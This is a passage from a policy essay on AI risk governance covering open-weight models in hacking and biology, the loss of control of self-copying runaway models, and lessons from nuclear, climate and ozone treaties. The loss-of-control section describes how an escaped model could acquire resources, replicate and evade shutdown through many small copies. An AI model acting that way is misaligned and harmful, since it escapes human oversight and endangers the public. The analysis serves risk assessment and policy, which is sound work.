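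Google's researchers attribute the year's rise in exploitation mainly to attackers quickly developing ways to exploit high-risk flaws, rather than to a surge in flaws unknown to the software's makers. In one case, a security company's AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Within four days of the announcement, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and within a week five more were too. Although defenders found the flaw first, some of their customers were still attacked before they were protected.

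Repairing flaws is another bottleneck. In November, a VulnCheck review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% therefore had a recorded fix. The ledger shows that finding flaws has become much quicker than repairing them, but not how many of the remaining flaws are dangerous or how long a typical repair will take. Maintainers had also had little time to deal with the latest reports. To cope, the volunteers behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have since late October handled all but the more serious reports in public, where more people can help but attackers can also read them.

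### Why the balance in hacking may shift

Until autumn 2026, the evidence mostly favoured defenders. In July, a VulnCheck researcher judged that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). In early November, British officials had still seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in discoveries. Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

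NCSC attributes the attacks to freely available hacking software combined with illegally resold access to closed models or with "cheap, capable open models". The attackers exploited known weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs, and good basic security would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The tools are also noisy and so easy to detect, although future versions may be stealthier. So the open-weight models of 2026 have mainly raised the number and speed of ordinary attacks. NCSC's account of real incidents did not yet include the inventive behaviour seen in AISI's test.

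David Chismon, NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when a break-in works, and a failed attempt has few consequences. Defenders have no such signal, and they act on live systems, where a bad automatic repair can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to approve each risky step, as Martin (2026) explains in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. In its annual report, NCSC nevertheless expects defenders to keep a structural advantage, because they own the network, can change it, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour on it. But it adds that this advantage "is not a given", according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

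The two views are compatible if attackers benefit sooner and defenders benefit more in the end. Talos expects the surge in newly discovered flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. A browser company that updates every week could then have a product with few flaws left to find. But an unsupported scanner on a hospital's network would still have its old flaws, and attackers would have better tools for finding them. Even CISA's strictest deadline gives US federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, while GLM-5.3 built its fastest attack on Firefox in 12 hours.

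Preparation can work against most hacking, but it will protect well-run organisations years before it protects others. The main exception is an attack that disables several essential services at once, or disables them for so long that people die.

### Biological attack

To cause an epidemic, an attacker has to plan the work, obtain biological materials and equipment, carry out difficult laboratory procedures, and release the pathogen. The disease must then spread faster than health agencies can contain it. A language model mostly helps with planning and with explaining why an experiment has failed, but it can't supply the materials or the manual skill needed for the laboratory work.

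Two studies published in early 2026 reached different results because they tested different steps in biological work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks, with tasks that resembled parts of the work needed to make a virus. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

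The laboratory trial is more relevant to an actual attack, but its percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. So the trial rules out a huge effect from the models of mid-2025, but not a moderate one. It doesn't measure what later models can do, or how much AI helps a biologist who already has the manual skills.

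Specialised biological AI tools, which predict or design proteins and other biological molecules, pose a separate problem. They mostly help people who already have some expertise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international panel of experts, notes that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. This shows that developers rarely think about misuse, or rarely act on it. Many of the tools without safeguards do nothing that an attacker would want, so they aren't all dangerous.

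DNA-synthesis screening can stop a dangerous plan before it reaches the laboratory. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who is ordering. AI can weaken this defence. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), researchers from Microsoft and elsewhere used AI to redesign harmful proteins on a computer and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. This is similar to patching ordinary software, except that a single missed order could have very serious consequences.

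Stockpiles help only after an outbreak has begun. A vaccine usually has to match the pathogen, and the first Covid-19 vaccine received approval almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Masks and other protective equipment don't have to match it, so they can slow the spread while a vaccine is developed. An outbreak that doubles every week grows about 20,000-fold in 100 days. If protective equipment and other precautions stretch the doubling time to two weeks, it grows about 140-fold. That is still a serious outbreak, but hospitals may keep working and a vaccine may arrive in time for most people.

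All the conditions that help defenders against hacking are weaker in biology. The attacker chooses when to start, the remedy takes months to reach people, and one successful attack may be enough. This makes biology the strongest case for restricting an AI capability, even though the evidence that AI helps novices in the laboratory is still thin. It is also a strong case for controlling materials, because such controls still work after a model is free to download.

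### Loss of control in open-weight models

Research on controlling AI usually assumes that the operator wants to control it. An AI company can monitor its model, limit what it can access and shut it down. Some writers on AI safety argue that nobody has a plan for an open-weight model whose operator takes none of these precautions, or deliberately tells it to act on its own. In April 2023, an anonymous developer gave a primitive AI agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. The agent achieved nothing, but the attempt showed that some people are willing to give an AI such a goal.

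The next step in the argument is that the usual safeguards are all missing. Users can remove a downloaded model's refusals. Companies may not report warning signs in their own models, and researchers disagree about which signs would be serious enough to stop a model's release. Even if one company withheld its model, a release by any other would expose everyone, and governments would have only the few months of the open-weight lag to introduce a worldwide ban.

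Prevention may still be possible, because a model needs several things to survive once it is running on its own. *RepliBench*, a set of tests that AISI published in 2025, covers four of them: getting hold of the weights, obtaining money and other resources, installing copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running. Models at the time could do many of the separate tasks, but struggled to pass identity checks or set up copies that would last. Those models are now well out of date. Publishing the weights also removes the first obstacle, because a runaway model can then download itself.

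Hardware remains a limit for the largest models. Even at half a byte for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 needs 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, which takes at least 18 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, one copy costs about $860 a day to run. A runaway model would have to earn that money, steal it, find a person willing to pay, or break into somebody else's machines. But small models reach the same level of capability within a year or so, and then a copy may run on a single consumer chip.

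A cloud company can close a runaway model's account, a bank can freeze its payments, and the police can seize a server. The operator can shut the model down if they want to and know where the copies are. Together, they would have an excellent chance of stopping one clumsy system in a commercial data centre. Their chances would be much worse against many small copies on private machines, since even MIRI's researchers expect inspectors to struggle to find sites with fewer than 100 chips. No organisation is responsible for coordinating such a shutdown across countries.

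Many researchers worry less about this danger than about loss of control inside AI companies, because they expect the companies' own models to stay ahead of open-weight ones. Defenders would then always have stronger AI and far more chips to run it on. This is a good argument while a runaway model is weak and has few chips, but it assumes that the stronger models are under control and that somebody uses them to protect the machines a runaway model would attack. A model that can break into badly guarded data centres can acquire more chips, and the December test suggests that a break-in may cost very little.

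One proposal is to stop publishing models shortly before they can survive and copy themselves without help. Developers would need to leave a wide margin, because people can add abilities to a model after its release. In early 2025, researchers taught an existing open-weight model to reason at length by training it on just 1,000 examples.

Resilience to misuse would help in some of these cases. A runaway model that runs on stolen computers needs unpatched machines and exposed passwords, just as a criminal does. When models from four companies reached real systems during security tests in summer 2026, most got in through basic weaknesses like these. Better passwords and quicker updates would have stopped many of those break-ins.

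Much of society's protection against criminals depends on their being human. They fear prison, need sleep, and rarely want to destroy the society they live in. A copied AI system has no body to arrest, and it can survive the loss of a thousand copies. It may also not need to break in anywhere if people willingly host it or let it make decisions. Defences against misuse increasingly rely on AI as well. Britain is spending £60 million on the first phase of Cyber Shield, a network of AI agents that will detect and block attacks. This is a sensible defence against criminals with open-weight models, but if the agents can't be trusted, it gives an unreliable system access to the organisations it protects, a problem that better patching and mask stockpiles would not solve.

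### Observations that would favour restriction or preparation

Governments could learn a lot about these balances within a year or two. The table lists some results that should change their priorities.

| Danger | Would favour preparation | Would favour restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Most users install fixes before attackers can exploit them, and discoveries level off as AI works through old code | Open-weight models take over networks that trained staff are actively defending, and unrepaired flaws keep piling up |
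| Biological attack | Novices with the newest models still fail in the laboratory, and nearly all DNA suppliers screen their orders | Novices with AI complete the laboratory work much more often, or AI designs keep passing updated screening |
| Loss of control | Hosting companies and police quickly find and remove runaway copies in realistic exercises | A model pays for its own computing for weeks, or keeps copies running while people try to remove them |

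The open-weight lag affects how much the last column should count. If the lag grew to two years, restricting closed models would give defenders time for major repairs. If it shrank to a month, open models would catch up before defenders could use the time, so preparation would be the better response even to alarming results, provided defences can reduce the danger. If they can't, a short lag would strengthen the case for an agreement that stops anyone from building the model.

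Governments can safely wait for real incidents before acting only where they could recover from them. A year of data on hacking attacks is useful evidence, and most of the damage done in that year can be repaired. In biology, governments would have to act on laboratory trials and tests of screening software, because the first clear incident might be a pandemic.

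## What nuclear governance shows

Governments that must act before the first disaster need some other reason to cooperate. Many people hope a shared sense of danger will be enough. Plan A depends on this, because American and Chinese leaders would accept its inspections partly out of shared fear. Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent. Since 1945 few people have doubted that they could destroy whole countries, so their history is a fair test of whether governments that agree on a danger go on to control it.

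### The first attempt

The United States began working on international control of atomic energy within months of destroying Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In March 1946, a group led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, produced the plan now called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

The group rejected a ban policed by inspectors because it unanimously concluded that inspection alone could not provide security (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*). Its reasons were not only technical. If rival states ran their own nuclear plants, each would have a motive to cheat, and they would argue endlessly about which activities were peaceful. The group therefore wanted an international body to control everything that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium and thorium mines. Anyone else who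 ran such a mine would be breaking the rules, whatever the ore was for.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, with penalties that no country could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. Trager (2022) notes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that the Soviet government also refused strict monitoring and sanctions. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

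The American and Soviet governments both understood what the bomb could do. They disagreed about who would be exposed while controls took shape, and fear of the bomb made each less willing to go first. President Truman also insisted that the Soviets would never build one, which must have made concessions look unnecessary.

### What prompted the later agreements

| Step | What prompted it | How long it took | What it left out |
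|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The bombing of Japan | Proposed after 10 months, never adopted | Everything |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 1957 | President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology | Almost 4 years | The great powers' weapons |
| Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 | The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 | 8 months | Any limit on weapons |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Radioactive fallout, then the Cuban crisis | 9 years from the first calls for a ban | Underground tests |
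| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Fear of many more nuclear states | 10 years from Ireland's first proposal | Existing arsenals, apart from a promise to negotiate |
| Stronger IAEA inspections, 1997 | The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 | 6 years | Countries that don't accept them |

The promise of cheap energy helped bring about the IAEA at least as much as fear did. The agency helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they don't divert it to weapons. Trager cites critics who think this bargain backfired because civilian help led some states to build weapons they would not otherwise have built.

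The Cuban Missile Crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. They set up a hotline soon afterward because it required little of either side and helped both even if neither trusted the other. The United States also developed locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization and, according to Trager, shared the technology with the Soviet Union.

Agreeing to limits was much harder. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, not findings from seismology.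 The two sides never agreed on a number, so the treaty they signed that August left out underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspections.

The NPT let the five states that had already tested a nuclear weapon keep their arsenals. Other members promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a commitment to disarmament talks. These terms suited the United States and the Soviet Union, which wanted few other states to have nuclear weapons.

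Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors visit the sites it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that it had run a large secret nuclear weapons programme, some of it at a site they had visited regularly. The IAEA then drew up rules that give inspectors access to undeclared places and let them take environmental samples. Governments had known for decades that a country might cheat, but they strengthened the rules only after Iraq had done so.

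Fear therefore strongly affected when governments acted, but had much less effect on what they agreed to. In a survey of arms control treaties since 1868, Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. For example, when the great powers agreed to give up biological weapons in 1972, they had nuclear weapons that worked better. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale.

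In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their medium-range land-based missiles, and inspectors watched them do it. Both sides had substitutes, since other missiles could still reach the same targets, so the treaty is not a counterexample to the claim above. It does show that rivals can accept intrusive inspection. The precedent is discouraging for advanced AI, because a government that expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power will see no substitute for it.

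### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them in 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of these as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built a few weapons in secret and then dismantled them.

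Kennedy was arguing for a test ban at the time and had reason to stress the danger, so the gap between his warning and the outcome overstates what governments achieved. The treaty is also only one of several explanations:

- American and Soviet allies had a protector with nuclear weapons, so they had less need of their own.
- The superpowers threatened countries that tried to build a bomb, including their own allies.
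- Bombs are expensive, and the material for them is hard to make.
- Many governments came to see nuclear weapons as illegitimate. Emery-Xu and colleagues think such norms explain much of the restraint, because building a bomb has become easier over time and few countries have done it.

These causes worked together, so nobody can measure how much the treaty contributed on its own. Some of them apply to AI better than others. A powerful country could promise its allies protection, or access to its best models, if they don't build their own. Neither offer would influence a terrorist group, and a norm restrains only people who care what others think of them. The nuclear record is therefore more encouraging about governments than about the small groups that could misuse an open-weight model.

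### Two agreements that ended

New START, signed in 2010, limited the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could deploy. It expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks had not started sooner (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

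The United States, China and Russia agree on the danger of nuclear war, yet all three are seeking to upgrade their arsenals. Their leaders reaffirmed in Shenzhen in November that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the three countries' plans include deploying more long-range weapons.

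The 2015 Iran nuclear deal (JCPOA) failed even though its inspections were unusually thorough. Iran limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67%, far below weapons grade, in return for sanctions relief. Carnegie Endowment's *An Obituary for the JCPOA* (2025) cites the arms control scholar Steven Miller, who says that no other state had ever willingly accepted so many constraints or so much openness. The United States withdrew in 2018 while Iran was still complying, and Iran later enriched some uranium to 60%. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and in September the UN restored sanctions on Iran.

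The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and it ended inspections there. By November 2026 Iran had not let inspectors return to the bombed sites or said what had happened to its highly enriched uranium (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The IAEA was also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had never been allowed to inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Deterrence by sabotage carries this risk, because an attack can wreck a project and leave the attacker knowing less about what survives.

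Both cases are relevant to how long an AI agreement would last. The United States left the Iran deal after three years because its government changed, and no inspection system could have prevented that. Each party to an AI agreement would have to plan for the possibility that its partner would leave even though it was complying itself.

### Three ways to govern a dangerous technology

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three kinds of international regime that might govern military uses of advanced AI. They also consider a fourth outcome, in which one country gets so far ahead that it can set the rules.

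| Regime | Who may build advanced AI | What inspectors must establish | What it needs most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation | A small club of powers | Whether chips or technology are reaching outsiders | A way to share the benefits without sharing the technology |
| Verified limits | Anyone, below an agreed ceiling | What large data centres are computing | Detection early enough to stop a violation |
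| International monopoly | One international body | Whether anyone else has enough chips | Control of the chip supply, and trust in the body |

**Nonproliferation** would copy the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A club of states would agree on rules for using the technology and compensate everyone else, for instance with access to advanced models through the developers' servers. Powerful states like this arrangement because they keep their position, and tracking goods that cross borders is less intrusive than watching what happens inside a country. But the club has to keep enforcing the rules even when its companies want to sell the technology and its allies want to buy it. After the Cold War, Western governments replaced strict controls on technology exports with a much weaker arrangement.

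It also works only if the club's members stop taking new risks to outdo each other. This was possible with nuclear weapons because, once a country can retaliate after any attack, another warhead adds little. The advantage from riskier AI might level off similarly if researchers learn to build safe systems that are almost as powerful as unsafe ones. If each riskier system brings a new advantage, a small club can still cause a catastrophe. The United States and China would certainly be members. Companies in both countries publish open-weight models, and the two governments would have to stop this before the club could keep advanced AI from outsiders.

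**Verified limits** would bind the great powers too, as Plan A and the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would. Inspectors must notice a violation and governments must stop it before the violator gains a decisive lead. If a violator needs six months to gain that lead, but inspectors take four months to notice and governments take another three to act, the response comes a month too late. States will also ask where they would stand if the agreement collapsed. The country in front has the most to lose from a shared ceiling, so limits are easier to agree on before anyone has a clear lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a ceiling might keep many competitors close to a breakthrough, increasing the number who could gain by cheating.

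**An international monopoly** would revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea by having one body do all the most advanced AI work and share the benefits. Inspectors would not need to know what private clusters were computing, because none would be allowed to be large enough for that work. The body would need control over the supply of advanced chips, and might have to keep its training methods secret. A government could capture it, or its staff could abuse their power. One crude safeguard is to put its computers where any major power could destroy them.

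Emery-Xu and colleagues consider nonproliferation the most feasible of the three, though they say it is too soon to know which would work best. They also acknowledge that a monopoly on frontier AI would not be enough if fairly modest AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Because open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, this is a serious weakness in nonproliferation too.

### How far chips resemble uranium

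Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make. One company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced ones, which gives governments a good place to apply controls. Inspectors can estimate how many bombs a country could build by accounting for its uranium, since each bomb needs its own. They can't estimate the number of AI models by counting chips in the same way, because the same chips can train one model after another and leave no physical trace of what they produced.

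A bigger difference is that AI models can be copied. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to find the uranium, whereas someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product. Nuclear inspectors can also count warheads without making them less destructive, but a list of the secret software flaws that a country's AI has found would let its rivals fix them. Governments will therefore resist showing inspectors their digital weapons.

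Nuclear technology has a useful dividing line between civilian and military work. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 3–5%, while weapons generally use about 90%, so a 3.67% limit in Iran could allow fuel for power generation while ruling out weapons-grade uranium. AI chips have no such dividing line, because the same chips can train a customer-service model or a hacking model. Daley draws on research that compares missile silos, which are easy to see and have only one purpose, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He places large computing clusters between the two, because they are visible from outside but their use is hard to determine without looking inside.

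Inspections may expose military and commercial secrets, and Daley thinks this problem could reinforce itself. The inspected country restricts access to protect its secrets, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI tools for analysing the data would help both inspectors and spies.

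Governments ran the first nuclear weapons programmes, but companies are building frontier AI, and a court can fine a company much more easily than it can punish a state. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this could make cooperation on AI easier than it was on nuclear weapons. But they expect governments to take more control once they see how powerful the technology is, so the advantage may not last.

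Governments could detect nuclear tests, and the public feared them. Fallout spread across borders, and instruments thousands of kilometres away picked up underground explosions. But a company may discover a dangerous AI capability in a private test that nobody outside notices. Satellites can show a large data centre, but not what its models can do. AI governance therefore has less of the shared evidence that helped bring about even the modest agreements of 1963.

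### If the uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking

In Toner's thought experiment, a bomb needs less and less uranium. A rough calculation shows how soon inspectors would have to watch ordinary landowners. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the form used in weapons, as roughly enough for a bomb. Ordinary soil contains about three parts per million of uranium, and only 0.7% of that is uranium-235, so more than a million tonnes of soil contain 25 kilograms of it.

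Suppose the amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb fell threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite for the computation needed to reach a given AI capability. After ten years, it would be about 59,000 (3¹⁰) times smaller. Less than half a gram would be enough, and two or three truckloads of soil, about 20 tonnes, would contain that much. Monitoring would have to expand from a few enrichment plants to places as ordinary as gardens.

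The NPT never faced this problem. Enrichment technology has improved, but physics still sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb, and that minimum has barely changed. Nuclear governance is therefore a poor precedent for keeping a fixed AI capability out of people's hands indefinitely, however well it has worked for uranium.

The analogy fits the largest training projects better. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that every six months, better methods halved the computation needed to train an image-recognition model, yet the most advanced models kept using more computation. Daley calls a big training run "a reasonably visible industrial event" that produces evidence before anyone can use the model. Toner is pessimistic about using features built into chips to stop terrorists, but thinks similar features could help the United States and China check compliance with an agreement on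 advanced AI. Inspectors would watch a few huge sites, as they do with enrichment plants. But they would learn only that somebody was training a large model, and people can make a model more capable afterwards without another big training run.

### Arms control in advance

Most nuclear controls came after the weapons existed. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue that governments and companies should agree on restraint earlier for AI, before armies depend on a system or a developer releases it. They fear that existing institutions are too weak to react in time. The 2026 conference to review the NPT ended without agreement, and negotiators had removed every mention of AI from the draft.

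In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, where Herzog and Potter work, brought more than 100 people from governments, AI companies and universities to Asilomar in California. The organisers later published seven principles, including meaningful human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons and a duty for AI developers to help manage risks in advance. They plan a second meeting in April 2027. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that they still have to reach people who aren't already convinced, since many companies and investors don't regard nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility.

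In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar and agreed on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms. They had already paused some of this research, although its risks were unproven. Such restraint was easier than it would be for AI because the pause was short, the scientists wanted to resume their work, and no country expected to gain a military lead by ignoring the rules. A later Asilomar conference on AI produced principles but no concrete measures to contain risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

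Technical preparation may be a better model. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and diplomats used much of that work in the comprehensive test ban treaty of 1996. Governments could start the same kind of work on AI without first agreeing how dangerous it is. Daley wants joint tests of what inspection systems can detect and what secrets they leak, in much shorter cycles than the nuclear work. Such work has limits, though, since the 1996 treaty has still not entered into force 30 years later.

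Some experts oppose AI arms control altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so much in it. A government that expects to win has good reason to refuse limits. Truman's did so when it thought its nuclear monopoly was safe, but the monopoly lasted only four years. If Washington similarly overestimates its lead in AI, it will face a stronger rival by the time it wants an agreement.

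## What climate policy shows

A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power may refuse limits even if it agrees that the danger is real. Climate policy is a simpler test of whether agreement on a danger leads to action, because no country expects to dominate its rivals by burning more coal. Governments have formally accepted the science many times since the 1990s, but global emissions have kept rising.

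### The agreements and the emissions record

In 1988 two UN bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its scientists assess published research, and its member governments approve each summary line by line. By 1995 the panel had concluded that the evidence pointed to a human influence on the climate, and in 2021 it called that influence unequivocal. Governments have negotiated three main agreements. The first, the UN framework convention, aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference in the climate system, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks*.

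| Year | Step | What governments agreed | Fossil CO₂ emissions that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | IPCC | Regular scientific assessments | About 22 billion tonnes |
| 1992 | Framework convention | A shared aim, without binding limits | About 23 billion tonnes |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | Rich countries would cut emissions about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–12 | About 24 billion tonnes |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | Each country would set its own target, to keep warming well below 2°C | About 35 billion tonnes |
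| 2026 | No new agreement | | 38.2 billion tonnes (projected) |

The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, and the protocol set no emissions limits for China or India. The Paris Agreement brought in nearly every country by letting each choose its own target, with no penalty for missing it.

The record shows some progress. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) reports that total CO₂ emissions, including those from deforestation, grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in energy demand. Fossil emissions are expected to fall by 0.4% in 2026, although the report attributes part of this to the conflict with Iran, which disrupted oil supplies. But emissions still greatly exceed what land and oceans absorb,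 so the amount of CO₂ in the air keeps rising and is now 54% above its pre-industrial level.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projects future warming each year. Its October 2026 update projects about 2.6°C by 2100 if countries keep their promises and 2.8°C under present policies, according to the Associated Press story *US is a big reason for the world losing ground*, published by KSL. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* had projected 2.3–2.5°C if countries kept their promises. UNEP attributes the worse outlook to the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to revised estimates of past emissions.

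That withdrawal, the second by the United States, took effect on 27 January 2026, and the country is due to leave the framework convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The Trump administration also announced in January that it would leave the IPCC. In October the panel's member governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on when to publish its next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Why a pivotal IPCC meeting in Ethiopia ended in ‘profound disappointment’* (2026).

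### Why agreement was not enough

The costs of cutting emissions come early and fall on particular people. When a coal mine closes, the miners know what they have lost and whom to blame at the next election. The benefit, slightly less warming, is spread over many decades and billions of people, most of whom will never notice it.

Countries face a similar problem among themselves. Suppose 50 equal countries can each make a cut that costs $10 billion, and each cut prevents $30 billion of damage, spread evenly across all 50. A country that acts alone pays $10 billion and gets back $0.6 billion. If all 50 act, each pays $10 billion and gains $30 billion. But a country that makes no cut while the other 49 do gains $29.4 billion and pays nothing. This is free-riding, and it can happen even if every government accepts all these figures.

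AI has the same problem with some dangers more than others. A company that publishes the weights of a dangerous model gets the users and the prestige, while the resulting attacks could happen anywhere. Its government has about as little reason to stop it as a country has to close its coal power stations. Kokotajlo argues that loss of control endangers the country that builds the system. That gives its government a reason of its own to stop, unless it thinks a rival's project is just as dangerous. Agreement on the science could therefore change more in AI than it did on climate, but mainly for loss of control.

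### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of governments doing better than they have on climate change. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable chemicals that companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift slowly into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them down and releases chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer.

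In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee how weak the evidence had been. Thirty years of measurements, he said, had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. The computer models' predictions changed with each refinement, and at existing emissions they showed no global loss for at least 20 years. Instruments on the ground had recorded less ultraviolet radiation, not more. In 1985 British scientists had reported that springtime ozone over part of Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. But the models had not predicted this "ozone hole", and most scientists considered it an anomaly that might have a natural cause.

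Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required them to halve their production and use of CFCs from 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s and to freeze their use of halons, a related group of chemicals.

The proof came in March 1988, when an international panel found that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7% to 3%, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. The panel also established that CFCs and halons were responsible. In June 1990, 93 countries agreed to end production of most of these chemicals, according to EBSCO's *U.N. Agreement Protects Ozone Layer*.

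#### Whether governments acted before proof

Benedick presents the treaty as preventive action against a speculative danger. He had reason to stress the uncertainty, because he had helped make the treaty and was urging senators to act on uncertain evidence. But his account is accurate as of the signing in September 1987, when nobody had shown that CFCs were thinning the ozone layer over populated areas.

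But the governments had more than theory to act on. Chemists had studied the mechanism for 13 years, and the ozone hole was real and alarming, though its cause was uncertain. AI has so far had no equivalent large, measured change in something everyone depends on.

The first step, a 50% cut, was also too small to solve the problem. Scientists later found that the ozone hole would be permanent even if chlorine in the atmosphere stopped rising. Governments agreed to end production only after they had the proof. The ozone treaty therefore shows that governments can take a limited and fairly expensive first step on incomplete evidence, but not that they will accept an adequate limit before the evidence is firm. A halt to superintelligence research would require them to accept such a limit.

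#### Limits that could change

The first step was useful largely because governments could tighten it quickly. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* traces this design to the Vienna Convention of 1985, which provided for research and monitoring but no controls. The Montreal Protocol added controls and set up expert panels to review the science, the technology and the costs at least every four years. Governments can then adjust the limits on chemicals already covered, and the new limits bind every member without new ratification. Adding a chemical takes a formal amendment. The list grew from 8 chemicals to more than 90.

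The original text also made the deeper cut the default. In the version Britain's foreign ministry published (FCDO, 1990), the 50% limit applied unless two thirds of the members voting, representing at least two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. A government that wanted to call off the cut therefore had to persuade most of the others, whereas in most treaties the government that wants a stricter limit has to do the persuading.

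#### Substitutes, trade and money

American companies opposed controls at first, but their trade association accepted international limits in September 1986, three months before formal negotiations began. European companies held out longer. They were so influential that American negotiators came across an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of a French chemical company.

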